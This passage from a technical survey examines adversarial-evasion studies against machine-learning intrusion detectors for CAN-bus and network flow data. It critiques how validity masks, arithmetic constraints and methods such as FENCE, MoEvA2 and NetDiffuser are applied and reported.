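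For CAN, a range taken from the data can be much stricter than the protocol's. Limits based on Groza and Murvay's recordings would forbid any change to messages whose data never varied, whereas the protocol's limits would allow any change. A receiver might well accept a new value in one of these messages, but a simple rule that the message never changes would catch it without machine learning. Recorded limits are therefore better suited to testing what could pass for ordinary traffic, and protocol limits to testing what the bus will carry.

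### Five detectors on the ROAD data

Hossain and Moriano tested this view directly. They trained five detectors on ROAD: a decision tree, three methods that combine many trees (random forest, extra trees and XGBoost) and a small neural network with four hidden layers. Each detector classifies one frame at a time, using only that frame's eight data bytes. They computed perturbations on a neural network with FGSM, BIM and PGD, then tried the results on all five detectors. They clipped each byte to 0–255, converted it to a whole number and used perturbation budgets of 1 and 5.

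They also held the identifier and the DLC fixed, but this had no effect on the attack because the detectors use neither as input. The attack could change every number the detectors receive. The experiment therefore tests only clipping and rounding, and it cannot show how much a mask weakens an attack.

The table shows the share of attack frames that each detector missed, before perturbation and after PGD with a budget of 5. The "before" figures are the missed frames divided by all attack frames of that type.

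| Attack | Decision tree | Random forest | Extra trees | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing (random data) | 0% → 31% | 0% → 33% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 51% | 2% → 4% |
| Coolant temperature | 30% → 67% | 31% → 67% | 31% → 67% | 31% → 83% | 100% → 100% |
| Speedometer | 3% → 45% | 3% → 53% | 3% → 19% | 3% → 50% | 25% → 21% |
| Reversing light off | 43% → 95% | 44% → over 99% | 43% → over 99% | 43% → 99% | 63% → 86% |
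| Reversing light on | 2% → 95% | 2% → 93% | 2% → 50% | 2% → 93% | 11% → 46% |

The last row is the best evidence for this view. Before perturbation, the decision tree missed 273 of 15,195 frames. Afterwards it missed 14,433, although no byte had changed by more than 5 and the bus would have carried every frame that kept its original length. Extra trees did better on that attack, but not on all of them. Hossain and Moriano conclude that the missed-attack rate for extra trees generally stayed below 0.6, but in their results it was 0.997 for the attack that switches the reversing light off.

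The coolant row is much weaker evidence than it looks. Hossain and Moriano report a missed-attack rate of 1.0 for the neural network and describe it as a complete failure to detect manipulated frames, but the rate is based on six frames. The network had also missed all 88 coolant frames before perturbation, so perturbing them could not have made detection worse. For the tree-based detectors, each of the six frames accounts for 17 percentage points, so the change from 31% to 67% could easily be chance.

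#### The missing frames

Oddly, only six of the recording's 88 coolant attack frames entered the perturbed test. Dividing the number of missed frames by the missed-attack rate gives the number of frames in each test.

| Attack | Attack frames in the data | Frames in the perturbed test |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 1,061 | about 627 |
| Coolant temperature | 88 | 6 |
| Speedometer | 17,221 | about 14,840 |
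| Reversing light off | 10,605 | about 6,390 |
| Reversing light on | 15,195 | about 15,190 |
| Correlated signals | 5,493 | 0 |

Hossain and Moriano's explanation for the correlated-signal attack is that they discarded frames that broke the validity rules, and no valid frame of this type was left to test. This can't be right if the method worked as they describe it. The identifier and DLC never change, clipping keeps every byte between 0 and 255, and the conversion makes every value a whole number, so every resulting frame should be valid. The paper also reports results for normal frames from the same recording, which went through the perturbation too.

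Some other step must have removed the frames, perhaps a filter that the paper doesn't describe or a mistake in preparing the data. The published figures don't show which step it was.

This attack may simply be easy to detect. It gives the four wheels mismatched speeds, according to *A Comprehensive Guide to CAN IDS Data* (2020), an early version of the ROAD paper by Verma and colleagues. *Evaluating lightweight unsupervised online IDS for masquerade attacks in CAN* (2024) ranks it as the easiest of five ROAD attacks to detect and the two reversing-light attacks as the hardest. Hossain and Moriano's detectors also caught almost every correlated-signal frame before perturbation, but a test with no frames in it can't show that they would have caught the perturbed ones.

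The perturbed tests contain about 37,000 attack frames, but the 30% of the data that Hossain and Moriano set aside for testing contains 14,899. If they used the same trained detectors throughout, at least 22,000 of the perturbed frames came from the training data. The "before" figures may therefore overstate how well the detectors work.

#### Gradients or noise?

PGD caused nearly all of the damage. On the reversing-light-on attack, the decision tree missed 273 frames before perturbation and 273 after FGSM or BIM, at both budgets. The neural network missed 1,674 frames before perturbation, 1,665 after FGSM or BIM, and 6,916 after PGD with a budget of 5.

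PGD is the only one of the three methods that starts from a random point. One possible explanation is that the gradient was zero for most frames, which can happen when a network is so confident that small changes barely affect its output. FGSM and BIM would then leave those frames unchanged, while PGD's random start would still alter them. In that case, the large missed-attack rates would measure how the detectors respond to random noise rather than to carefully chosen changes.

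This is uncertain. Hossain and Moriano's summary score for normal and attack frames together falls sharply under FGSM, from 0.93 to about 0.12 for the decision tree, and the error counts don't account for the drop. They don't report a comparison with random changes of the same size, which would help settle the question.

Small changes to the data bytes hid many attack frames from detectors that classify each frame on its own. This practical finding would hold even if noise caused most of the effect. Hossain and Moriano avoid claiming that the altered frames keep their physical meaning. A change of up to 5 in a byte can flip the bit that controls the reversing light.

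### Masks over signals instead of bytes

A finer mask avoids several of these problems. Cerracchio and colleagues (2024) added synthetic attacks to about two hours of ReCAN traffic from a Giulia Veloce. They didn't have the manufacturer's signal layout, so they estimated it from how often each bit changes and sorted the bits of each message into five types.

| Type | How it behaves | Can the perturbation change it? |
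|---|---|---|
| Constant | Never changes | No |
| Physical value | A group of bits, such as a speed or wheel position | Yes |
| Flag | A single bit that changes independently of its neighbours | Yes |
| Checksum | Looks random | No |
| Counter | Rises by one with each frame | No |

The detectors take only physical values and flags as input, so a perturbation can't change a counter or a checksum. An attacker would still need to update the checksum before sending the frame. The sorting of fields into these types is also an estimate, and an error in it would put the mask in the wrong place.

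Cerracchio and colleagues divide each signal by the largest value its bits can hold, which gives one number between 0 and 1. A nine-bit signal with a value of 300 becomes 300/511, or about 0.587. A two-byte speed is now a single input, so a change of 0.02 always means 2% of the signal's range, and moving from 255 to 256 changes the input no more than any other step of one. No padding is needed, because each identifier has its own list of signals. Flags are still a problem, because a step has to cover half the range to flip one.

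Most detectors in this study classify a window of 40 frames, and an attacker can alter only the frames they inject. The mask therefore has a 1 for signals in injected frames and a 0 for everything in genuine frames.

#### Three ways to take a step

Cerracchio and colleagues tried three algorithms. All three apply the mask, clip, round and then check the score, stopping as soon as it drops below the alarm threshold.

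The step-decay version of BIM uses the signs of the gradient but multiplies the step size by a constant factor below 1 each time, so that the attack doesn't keep jumping back and forth across a good solution. With rounding, the attack soon stops changing the input. On a whole-number signal, steps that start at 4 and halve each time go 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, and rounding removes every step from 0.25 onwards. If the first step is too small to flip a flag, no later step will flip it either.

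The Euclidean version divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, so inputs with steeper slopes move further. In the pseudocode, the mask comes after this division, which shortens the step. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4) and the second number is frozen. Dividing by the length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), and the mask leaves (0.6, 0), so the attack moves only 60% of the intended distance. In a window of 40 frames with equal slopes and one injected frame, it would move 1/√40 of the distance, or about 16%, and rounding might then erase the step. Applying the mask before the division would keep the step at its full length.

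The third algorithm adapts DeepFool, which treats the detector as linear. DeepFool calculates how far the input must move to reach the threshold, then moves it slightly further. The calculation assumes that every input can change. With the same gradient of (3, 4) and the second number frozen, a step meant to reach the threshold exactly would cover only 9/25, or 36%, of the gap in score, so the algorithm has to repeat the calculation several times.

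None of the three has an overall budget. A signal can travel anywhere within its range, provided that it gets there in enough steps.

#### Detection rates

Cerracchio and colleagues tested six detectors on 12 identifiers. The table compares CANdito, an autoencoder from earlier work by some of the same researchers, with a smaller network that predicts the next frame from the previous 39. In the replay attack, old genuine data replaces the current data. In the gradual attack, one signal moves over 25 frames towards a value the attacker wants.

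| Attack and detector | Detection rate before | Step-decay BIM | Euclidean BIM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, CANdito | 66.2% | 65.6% | 62.5% | 57.3% |
| Replay, short predictor | 39.5% | 18.4% | 18.8% | 17.2% |
| Gradual change, CANdito | 92.0% | 91.5% | 91.5% | 88.4% |
| Gradual change, short predictor | 81.0% | 57.3% | 37.4% | 30.9% |

The attack barely affected CANdito, while the predictor lost more than half of its detections in most cases. Cerracchio and colleagues attribute CANdito's resistance to the fact that it rebuilds the whole window. Changing any frame also changes the target the network must reproduce, so the attack makes slow progress.

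Perturbations computed on a different network, a longer predictor, lowered CANdito's detection of injected replays from 72.7% to 55.9%. Perturbations computed on CANdito itself lowered it only to 65.8%. An attack is usually strongest when the attacker has full knowledge of the detector, but here it was weaker, probably because the search on CANdito progressed slowly and often failed to finish. A white-box test can therefore make a detector look more robust than it is.

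The lack of a perturbation budget also matters. Against the short predictor's replay detection, DeepFool's largest change within a frame averaged 47% of a signal's range, compared with 4% for step-decay BIM, yet the detection rates were almost the same. Both sets of frames satisfy the mask and the ranges, but changes as large as DeepFool's can bring a forged signal back close to its genuine value, so the attack no longer has any effect.

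The mask also makes a perturbation depend on the surrounding traffic, because the genuine frames in the window stay unchanged and affect the score as much as the injected ones do. Cerracchio and colleagues took sequences that had completely evaded detection and looked for other moments in the traffic when they would work again. Two of the 12 identifiers changed so slowly that this often succeeded. For the other ten, there were few suitable moments, and successful reuse needed an average of more than 37 matching frames beforehand. An attacker who can't predict the traffic could therefore send valid frames and still trigger the alarm.

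In follow-up experiments in June 2025, the group added a black-box attacker. Their three algorithms lowered the detection rate by an average of 7.76%, 20.13% and 30.88% with white-box knowledge, and by 2.02%, 5.21% and 10.41% with black-box knowledge. The black-box reductions are about a quarter to a third as large. All these effects are far smaller than the highest rates on ROAD, but the finer mask may not be the reason, because the ReCAN detectors mostly evaluate 40 frames together, and the attacks and the car were also different.

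### Masks based on what an attacker controls

CAN researchers base their masks on the frame format. Li based the masks for flow records on which columns an attacker at the sending end could set, and sorted the columns into three groups. Attackers directly control their own byte counts, packet counts and TCP flags. They indirectly influence statistics such as connection rates, which depend on sustained behaviour. They don't control the other side's replies or the network's delays. The mask allows changes only to the columns that attackers directly control.

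Some columns are hard to place. Li gives duration as an example, since who controls it varies from one setting to another.

Li tested seven large language models and conventional detectors such as LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. The language models received each flow record as a line of text and replied with a label. The attacker had no access to any of the detectors, so Li computed the perturbations on a surrogate, another tree-based model. The table shows PGD success rates averaged over perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 0.5.

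| Dataset | Columns under direct control | Language models | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 20 of 41 | 29% | 32% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 15 of 41 | 29% | 33% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 of 25 | 69% | 48% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | 54% | 8% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 31% | 44% |

Freezing half or more of the columns, as Li did on four of the five datasets, clearly doesn't make the detectors safe. The rates overstate evasion, though, because Li counts any wrong label as a success, including a normal flow labelled as an attack, one type of attack labelled as another, and a reply with no recognisable label. Even when Li counts only attack flows, the rates include attacks misclassified as other attacks, which still raise an alarm.

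Li also compared guided perturbations with random changes to the same columns, which the ROAD study did not do. A tree-based surrogate has no usable gradient, so Li estimated the slopes by raising each column by 0.001 and measuring the change in loss. A tree's output changes only when a value crosses one of its thresholds, so many of these estimates will be zero, and the method might do no better than chance. On RT-IoT2022, guided perturbations fooled one language model 61% of the time, compared with 45% for random changes. On HIKARI-2021, the figures were 13% and 9%. Guidance helped, but most of the success came from changing the columns at all. When Li presented the same records to the model in a different text format, random changes did as well as guided ones or better.

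Rounding also affected the results. Li left fractions in the main experiments, so a flow could have 3.7 packets. In a separate check on NSL-KDD, rounding the 17 whole-number columns had no measurable effect at a budget of 0.01, but it lowered the success rate by 3.6% at 0.05 and by 22% to 26% at 0.15 and above. Part of the success at large budgets therefore came from values that no real flow could have.

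The study's violation rate is zero, but it doesn't measure any of this. Li counts a violation only when a frozen column changes, and the code restores those columns after every attack, so the rate would be zero whatever the altered records looked like. Li acknowledges this and treats the rate as a check on the code. Li also calls the mask "necessary but not sufficient" for real traffic, because it doesn't enforce whole numbers, keep related columns consistent or check that the attack still works.

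Masks and value ranges are therefore closer to being enough for CAN frames than for flow records. If a researcher fixes the identifier and DLC, masks the padding and rounds the data bytes, a controller can send the resulting frame. A flow record that passes the same kind of check may still have a changed byte count that doesn't match its frozen transfer rate, and no traffic could produce such a record.

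## The view that relations between fields must hold too

Suppose a flow record lists 10 packets, 5,000 total bytes and a mean packet size of 500 bytes. A perturbation raises the mean to 700 bytes and leaves the other fields unchanged. Packets of 700 bytes are ordinary, so the record still passes every range check. But 10 packets with a mean size of 700 bytes total 7,000 bytes, so no set of packets could produce this record.

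A researcher can repair the record by recomputing the columns that depend on the new mean. Total bytes becomes 10 × 700 = 7,000, and the rate becomes 7,000 / 2 = 3,500. The record now describes traffic that could exist, but three columns have changed instead of one. If the detector treats a high byte rate as a sign of an attack, the repaired record may look more suspicious than the original.

The argument for checking relations as well as ranges is that a mask or range tests one column at a time, whereas the program that makes flow records calculates most of its columns from the same few measurements. If all ten packets in the example were 500 bytes long, the record's largest packet size would have to rise too, because a mean can't exceed the maximum.

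### Kinds of rule

The rules that researchers apply to flow records fall into five kinds.

| Kind of rule | Example | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fields that may not change | The protocol stays the same | A TCP flow becomes a UDP flow |
| Allowed values | Time-to-live is at most 255 | Time-to-live is 257 |
| One of many categories | Exactly one protocol column is 1 and the rest are 0 | TCP is 0.7 and UDP is 0.3 |
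| Arithmetic relations | Total bytes equals packets times mean packet size | 10 packets, a mean of 700 and a total of 5,000 |
| Statistical resemblance | Packet sizes keep their usual average and spread | Every flow has packets of exactly 1,400 bytes |

Alhussien and colleagues use four types, because they count categories as a kind of allowed value. Their formula for a category requires its columns to add up to 1, and their formula for yes-or-no columns allows any value from 0 to 1. A record that is 0.7 TCP and 0.3 UDP satisfies both, so a sound check must also require each column to be exactly 0 or 1.

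Their arithmetic type also includes looser relations. If one column tends to rise with another, they fit a straight line to the data and try to keep the altered record on it. Real flows scatter around such a line, so a record off the line may be unusual but isn't impossible.

Statistical resemblance is a looser requirement still. The mean and standard deviation of an altered column must stay close to their original values across a batch of flows. If half of the flows gain 100 bytes and the other half lose 100, the mean stays the same even though every record has changed.

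#### White-box and black-box results

Alhussien and colleagues ran each attack in its ordinary form and then adjusted the result to each rule in turn. Two of the attacks were white-box: DeepFool, and the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W), which balances the size of the change against the detector's confidence in the wrong label. The target was a neural network that classified 95% of unaltered flows correctly. They used two datasets, UNSW-NB15 and IoT-23, the second of which contains traffic from household devices, some of them infected. The table gives the share of altered flows that the network mislabelled, including normal flows that it labelled as attacks.

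| Attack and dataset | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, UNSW-NB15 | 99.99% | 0.001% or less |
| DeepFool, IoT-23 | 95.15% | 34.36% |
| C&W, UNSW-NB15 | 99.30% | 42.20% |

DeepFool collapses on UNSW-NB15 probably because it stops almost as soon as the flow crosses the decision boundary, where the detector's label changes. Nearly any later adjustment can then push the flow back across.

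The black-box attack, zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), estimates each slope by querying the detector with slightly higher and slightly lower values. It fooled a decision tree at most about 20% of the time on UNSW-NB15, and the rules made little difference. About 75% of its altered flows were valid even before the rules were applied, far more than for the white-box attacks. Alhussien and colleagues attribute this to ZOO's use of a surrogate. But ZOO may simply have changed very little, since most slopes estimated on a tree are zero, as in Li's experiments, and an unchanged flow is always valid.

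After the adjustment, all of ZOO's flows were valid, but only 80.88% of DeepFool's and 75.85% of C&W's were. Alhussien and colleagues suggest that the remaining flows were invalid because of outliers in the data and side effects of the changes. Their procedure could cause such side effects because it applies each rule once, and satisfying one rule can break another. For example, it might correct a flow's mean packet size to match its total bytes, then shift the total to restore the column's average, so that the mean and total no longer match.

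The C&W success rate therefore includes some invalid flows. If 24% of the flows in that test were invalid, the share that both fooled the network and were valid could be between 18% and 42%.

### FENCE: changing related fields together

Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, keep the record consistent throughout the attack instead of repairing it at the end. They sort related columns into families and choose one representative column for each. The attack then repeats these steps:

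1. Compute the gradient for every column the attacker may change, and pick the column with the largest value.
2. If that column belongs to no family, move it along the gradient and keep the result within the distance limit.
3. If it belongs to a family, move the family's representative, then recompute the other members with their formulas.
4. If the record is now too far from the original, halve the step and try again.
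5. Stop when the detector labels the record benign or the attack runs out of attempts.

The distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the opening example, total bytes could be the representative. Suppose the gradient raises it from 5,000 to 9,000, so the mean becomes 900 and the rate 4,500. If the distance then exceeds the limit, the attack halves the step, and the total becomes 7,000, the mean 700 and the rate 3,500. The fields remain arithmetically consistent at every stage.

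FENCE has update functions for ranges, ratios, categories, sums, quotients and the rule that an average lies between the minimum and the maximum. A survey in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) places it among the attacks that handle the most types of constraint. Someone still has to define the families and representatives for each new application.

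#### The botnet experiment

Chernikova and Oprea tested FENCE on CTU-13, a set of connection logs from a Czech university that includes traffic from botnets (groups of infected computers under one controller). One detector classified each connection separately. The attacker could increase only the bytes sent, the packets sent and the duration, and every attack succeeded within a distance of 2. But the detector was weak, with an F1 score of 0.70 (1 is perfect).

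A better detector, with an F1 score of 0.97, used 756 statistics that summarise an internal computer's connections on each port over one minute. The attacker could influence 432 of them, and only by adding connections. FENCE evaded this detector 99% of the time at a distance of 16. At a distance of 12, the detector's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.12. The AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random malicious example higher than a random benign one, so guessing would give 0.5.

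In one successful example, the attacker adds 12 connections on port 443, the usual port for encrypted websites. Each has 87 packets of 1,292 bytes, or 112,404 bytes per connection and about 1.35 million in total. The attacker leaves the existing malicious connections unchanged, so the botnet can keep operating.

#### The malicious-domain experiment

The other experiment used a company's web logs. The detector used 89 columns, 31 of which the attacker could change, to classify domains as malicious or not. The table shows the results at a distance limit of 20 for 412 malicious domains that the detector had classified correctly.

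| Attack | Domains that fooled the detector | Follows the relations? |
|---|---|---|
| FENCE | 98.3% | Yes |
| FENCE with columns chosen at random | 91.7% | Yes |
| FENCE with random columns and random amounts | 57% | Yes |
| C&W | 98% | No |
| C&W, then repair | 2 of 412 | Yes |

Examples from the C&W attack show why the relations matter. In one, a single computer contacted the domain and made 233.56 connections, yet the average number of connections per computer was 59.94. With only one computer, the average must equal the total. Repairing such examples afterwards ruined almost all of them, while FENCE, which applies the rules during the attack, did as well as the unrestricted attack. The rules alone therefore don't explain why repair did poorly, and the cause was applying them only after the attack.

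FENCE's examples can be consistent but impractical. To disguise one domain, the attack raised its registration age from 349 to 3,616. If the unit is days, the attacker would have to wait almost nine years. Chernikova and Oprea acknowledge this difficulty and note that the mask could keep this column unchanged.

### Four ways to enforce a rule

A researcher can add a penalty for broken rules to the loss, project the record onto the set that satisfies the rules after each step, recompute the dependent columns, or discard the records that break the rules. These methods provide different guarantees.

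| Method | Guarantees | Does not guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Nothing by itself; it only discourages violations | That the final record obeys any rule |
| Projection | All the listed rules hold, if the projection is exact | That the record still fools the detector |
| Recomputation | Each formula holds exactly | That the new values stay in range, within the budget and on the benign side |
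| Discarding | Every surviving record passes the checks | That any record survives |

#### Penalties

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, turn each rule into a number that is zero when the rule holds. For a rule that $a = b$, the penalty is $|a-b|$. For $a \le b$, it is $\max(0, a-b)$. If two rules must both hold, the penalties add up, and if either will do, the smaller one counts. In the opening example, the altered record has a mean of 700, while 5,000 bytes divided by 10 packets is 500, so the penalty is 200. The attack then looks for

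$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \sum_i \mathrm{penalty}(x+\delta, \omega_i),$$

where each $\omega_i$ is a rule. A record that fools the detector very well can make up for a broken rule, so the maximum may lie at an impossible record. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) gives each rule an adjustable weight, known as a Lagrange multiplier, which lets the attack enforce some rules more strictly than others. The final record still needs a check.

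#### Projection

In projection, the nearest valid record depends on the units. The altered record has 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and a mean of 700. If the rate is ignored, the nearest consistent record in raw units has 5,020 bytes and a mean of 502, so projection removes almost all of the perturbation.

If both columns are scaled to a range of 0 to 1, with maximums of 100,000 bytes for the total and 1,500 bytes for the mean, a change of 2,000 in the total becomes smaller than a change of 200 in the mean. The nearest consistent record then has 6,956 bytes and a mean of 696, so projection keeps nearly all of the perturbation. Two researchers using the same data and rule but different scaling could reach opposite conclusions about a detector.

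#### Recomputation and discarding

Recomputation avoids this problem because the researcher decides in advance which columns can vary freely and which are calculated from them. It also takes little computation, since it only evaluates formulas. But it can push a calculated column out of range. For example, doubling the total bytes of ten 900-byte packets gives a mean of 1,800 bytes, more than an ordinary network packet can hold, so ranges have to be checked both before and after recomputation.

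Discarding invalid records works reasonably well for inequalities, which many altered records satisfy by chance. It is nearly useless for exact equations, because an attack that changes total bytes and mean packet size independently will almost never produce values that match.

#### A comparison on the botnet data

Simonetto and colleagues compared several methods on the version of CTU-13 that Chernikova and Oprea prepared. They defined 360 relations between columns and kept 324 columns fixed. The table shows the results for 389 botnet examples against a neural network.

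| Method | Obeys the rules within the distance limit | Fools the detector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD without rules | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PGD, then a solver finds a nearby valid record | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD with penalties and some repairs | 0% | 17.57% | 0% |
| Genetic search with penalties | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If a researcher ran plain PGD and discarded the records that broke the rules, no records would be left. The detector would look perfectly robust, even though the genetic search fooled it every time with records that obeyed all the rules.

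The genetic search, MoEvA2, starts with many copies of the original record, which is valid by definition. It mixes and mutates the copies, then keeps those that best combine a low malice score, a small change and a low penalty. It uses the same penalty functions as the PGD version, so they don't explain why PGD failed. PGD may have failed partly because it changes columns in fixed steps, which rarely satisfy an equation exactly. MoEvA2 succeeded only 5.41% of the time against a random forest on the same data, so its perfect score doesn't carry over to every detector.

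### Patterns from recorded traffic

Some methods learn their limits from examples instead of taking them from equations. *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (2022) introduced the Adaptative Perturbation Pattern Method (A2PM), which learns separate patterns for each class of attack. According to *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (2023), one kind of pattern records the interval of values in a column, and another records which values occur together in several columns. A2PM perturbs a malicious flow within these patterns until the detector mislabels it or the attempts run out. The 2023 study allowed 30 attempts, and *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) allowed 15.

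The separate patterns keep an altered flow consistent with its class of attack, which arithmetic can't do. Vitorino (2023) argues in *Realistic Adversarial Machine Learning to improve Network Intrusion Detection* that a flow needs this consistency as well as being valid for the network. Slowloris, for example, ties up a web server by keeping many connections open and sending very little on each. A flow with a high byte rate can be valid, but it isn't a plausible Slowloris flow.

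Limiting each field to an interval doesn't enforce equations between fields. If Slowloris flows in the data have mean packet sizes from 100 to 800 bytes and totals from 1,000 to 9,000 bytes, a record with 10 packets, a mean of 700 and a total of 5,000 fits both intervals, even though its total should be 7,000. Checking against recorded combinations works better for categories, such as which services occur with which protocols, because they have few possible values.

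#### NetDiffuser

Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026), in *NetDiffuser*, try to avoid relations by perturbing only columns that are nearly independent of the rest. They compute the correlation $r$ between every two columns, convert it to a distance,

$$d = \sqrt{2(1-r)},$$

and group the columns that lie close together. The attack may change only those outside the groups. This left 16 of 39 columns on UNSW-NB15, 30 of 77 on CICIDS2017 and 27 of 78 on CICDDoS2019.

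The distance is 0 for two columns that always rise together, about 1.41 for two unrelated columns, and 2 for two columns that always move in opposite directions. The method therefore treats columns that move in opposite directions as even less related than columns with no connection. Correlation can also miss rules that involve three columns or set only a limit. Kumar and colleagues give the smallest forward packet size as an example of an independent column but concede that changing it can affect the mean.

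The perturbation comes from a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data in many small steps. After each step, NetDiffuser slightly changes the free columns to move the classifier towards a wrong label, and the next step makes the record more like real traffic again. This brought the altered flows much closer to real ones. On UNSW-NB15, one measure of the difference between them fell from 0.152 for FGSM to 0.019 for NetDiffuser with FGSM steps.

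The altered flows were also harder to recognise as adversarial. Kumar and colleagues tested two filters meant to catch adversarial examples before they reach the detector. On the same dataset, the AUC of one filter, Artifact, fell from 0.9985 to 0.5021, about the same as guessing, and the AUC of the other, MANDA, fell from 0.918 to 0.758.

Without a filter, however, NetDiffuser was the weaker attack. FGSM cut the detector's accuracy from 89% to 16%, while NetDiffuser cut it only to 66%. With MANDA as the filter, accuracy under FGSM recovered to 62%, but under NetDiffuser it dropped further, to 47%. Kumar and colleagues measure success by the relative loss of accuracy after filtering, which is 47% for NetDiffuser and 30% for FGSM. Without the filter's mistakes, NetDiffuser's figure would be about 26%.

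They compared distributions and correlations and inspected a sample by hand, but none of these checks tests the arithmetic of individual records. A record with 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and a mean packet size of 510 bytes would hardly affect the results, though it is as impossible as one with a mean of 700.

### One perturbation for every flow

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each flow. A universal perturbation is a single change that an attacker adds to all flows. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, tested one against a detector trained with deep reinforcement learning, in which it learned by trial and error from rewards for correct labels.

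The attack searches for changes that move flows deep into the detector's benign region, because the same changes should then also work for similar flows. For each flow in a small sample, it finds several altered versions that fool the detector and measures how far each lies from the decision boundary. It then adjusts the shared perturbation to increase the largest of these distances.

The perturbation directly changes five columns: the packet and byte counts in each direction, and the duration. Formulas determine eight related columns. For example, the average packet size is total bytes divided by total packets, and the download-to-upload ratio is backward packets divided by forward packets, rounded down to a whole number. All other columns stay fixed.

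On CICIDS2018, the detector missed about 20% of malicious flows at a budget of 0.04 and 72% at 0.09, where the budget is a Euclidean distance with columns scaled from 0 to 1. The highest miss rates were about 43% on NSL-KDD and 78% on UNSW-NB15. A variant that shifts more of the budget to the most influential columns raised the miss rate by about 10 percentage points at small budgets.

It isn't clear that the altered flows satisfy even the eight formulas. Adding 2,000 bytes raises the average packet size by 200 in a flow of 10 packets but by only 20 in a flow of 100, so the related columns need a different change in each flow. Zhang and colleagues' equations recalculate each flow separately, but their pseudocode recalculates the perturbation once and adds the result to every flow. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, most of the altered flows would not satisfy the formulas.

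Another problem is that Zhang and colleagues shrink the perturbation after the recalculation if it exceeds the budget, which can make the recalculated values wrong again. Suppose the perturbation adds 10 packets and 1,000 bytes to a flow of 10 packets and 5,000 bytes. The average packet size falls from 500 to 300 bytes, which is correct for 6,000 bytes in 20 packets. Halving every change gives 15 packets, 5,500 bytes and an average of 400, but the correct average is now 367. FENCE avoids this by shrinking only the representative column's step and then recomputing the other columns.

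Two of the five columns also describe traffic from the other side of the connection, which Li's masks treat as outside the attacker's control.

### Signals that must agree on the CAN bus

CAN signals are related too, sometimes within one frame. The frame that Longari and colleagues describe carries two accelerator readings, a counter and a checksum. The checksum has to match the rest of the data, and if the two readings come from sensors on the same pedal, they should agree.

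Other relations connect several frames. Suppose a car's engine turns 2,400 times a minute, the gears reduce this by a factor of 8, and each turn of a wheel moves the car 2 metres. The wheels then turn 300 times a minute, and the car travels 600 metres a minute, or 36 km/h. If a forged frame reports 72 km/h in the same gear, the reported engine speed should be 4,800 turns a minute. The forged speed must also be consistent with the previous reported speed. A car accelerating at 10 metres per second squared gains only 0.36 km/h between frames sent 10 milliseconds apart.

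A realistic rule would allow related speed readings to differ by a few per cent, because the outer wheels turn faster in a bend, a wheel can slip, and frames with different identifiers arrive at different times.

Recomputing related values is also much harder on a CAN bus than for flow records. When an attacker sends longer packets, the monitoring program calculates the new mean and rate automatically. But when an attacker forges the vehicle speed on a CAN bus, the engine speed may come from a different ECU, which keeps sending the true value. The attacker then has to forge that ECU's frames as well, or keep the forged speed so close to the real one that it has little effect.

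For relations between fields, the main difference between network and vehicle-bus data is that no real traffic matches a flow record with the wrong total, while any controller can send a CAN frame with a speed that contradicts the engine data. The correlated-signal attack in ROAD used mismatched wheel speeds and affected a real car, yet a rule that requires wheel speeds to agree would reject it as invalid.

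For CAN, a test of validity should include only some relations between fields, such as a checksum or counter that the receiver verifies. Agreement between physical signals mostly affects how easily a detector could notice the attack. A researcher can reasonably require this agreement of an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but should report it separately from validity.

### Incomplete rules

Critics of this view object that nobody can write down every rule. Zhang and colleagues' list shows how easy it is to miss some. Their perturbation changes a flow's duration but keeps the mean gap between packets fixed. If a flow of 10 packets grows from 2 to 4 seconds, the mean of its nine gaps must grow from 0.22 to 0.44 seconds.

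Written rules can also be wrong. Alhussien and colleagues define the mean gap as the duration divided by the number of packets, which gives 0.2 seconds for the 2-second flow. A program that averages the nine gaps between packets reports 0.22 seconds, so an exact check based on their definition would reject the genuine record.

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, measured how much a partial list of rules can miss. Zaro clipped each column to its range in the training data, rounded whole-number columns and sorted each minimum, mean and maximum into the right order. Between 74% and 93% of the altered flows still broke at least one of eight arithmetic relations. Sorting guarantees that the mean lies between the minimum and maximum, but not that it matches the total. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*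 (2026) recomputes dependent columns but does not claim that editing real packets could produce every altered record.

Supporters reply that a program can learn the rules from recorded traffic. *XION* (2026) predicts each column of a flow record from a few others, and the median prediction explains 99% of the variation in benign traffic. Such predictions would catch many gross inconsistencies that no written rule covers, although their margin of error makes them less exact than an equation.

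A learned rule can also be wrong where its data is incomplete. In FENCE's botnet example, each added TCP connection sends 87 packets and receives none. Chernikova and Oprea assume this for simplicity, but an ordinary TCP program can't send that much data until the other side has answered its opening SYN. Their written rules don't cover replies. The same logs already contain a TCP connection with 110 packets sent and none received, probably because the monitor recorded only part of it, so a rule learned from them might not reject the added connections either.

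## The view that only altered traffic counts

An attacker on a network sends packets, and software on the defender's side turns them into flow records. On the strictest view, a perturbation is therefore valid only if the attacker could send traffic that would produce it. Researchers who take this view alter the packets, run the software again and give the detector the new records. They don't need a list of arithmetic rules, because the software calculates the values in each record.

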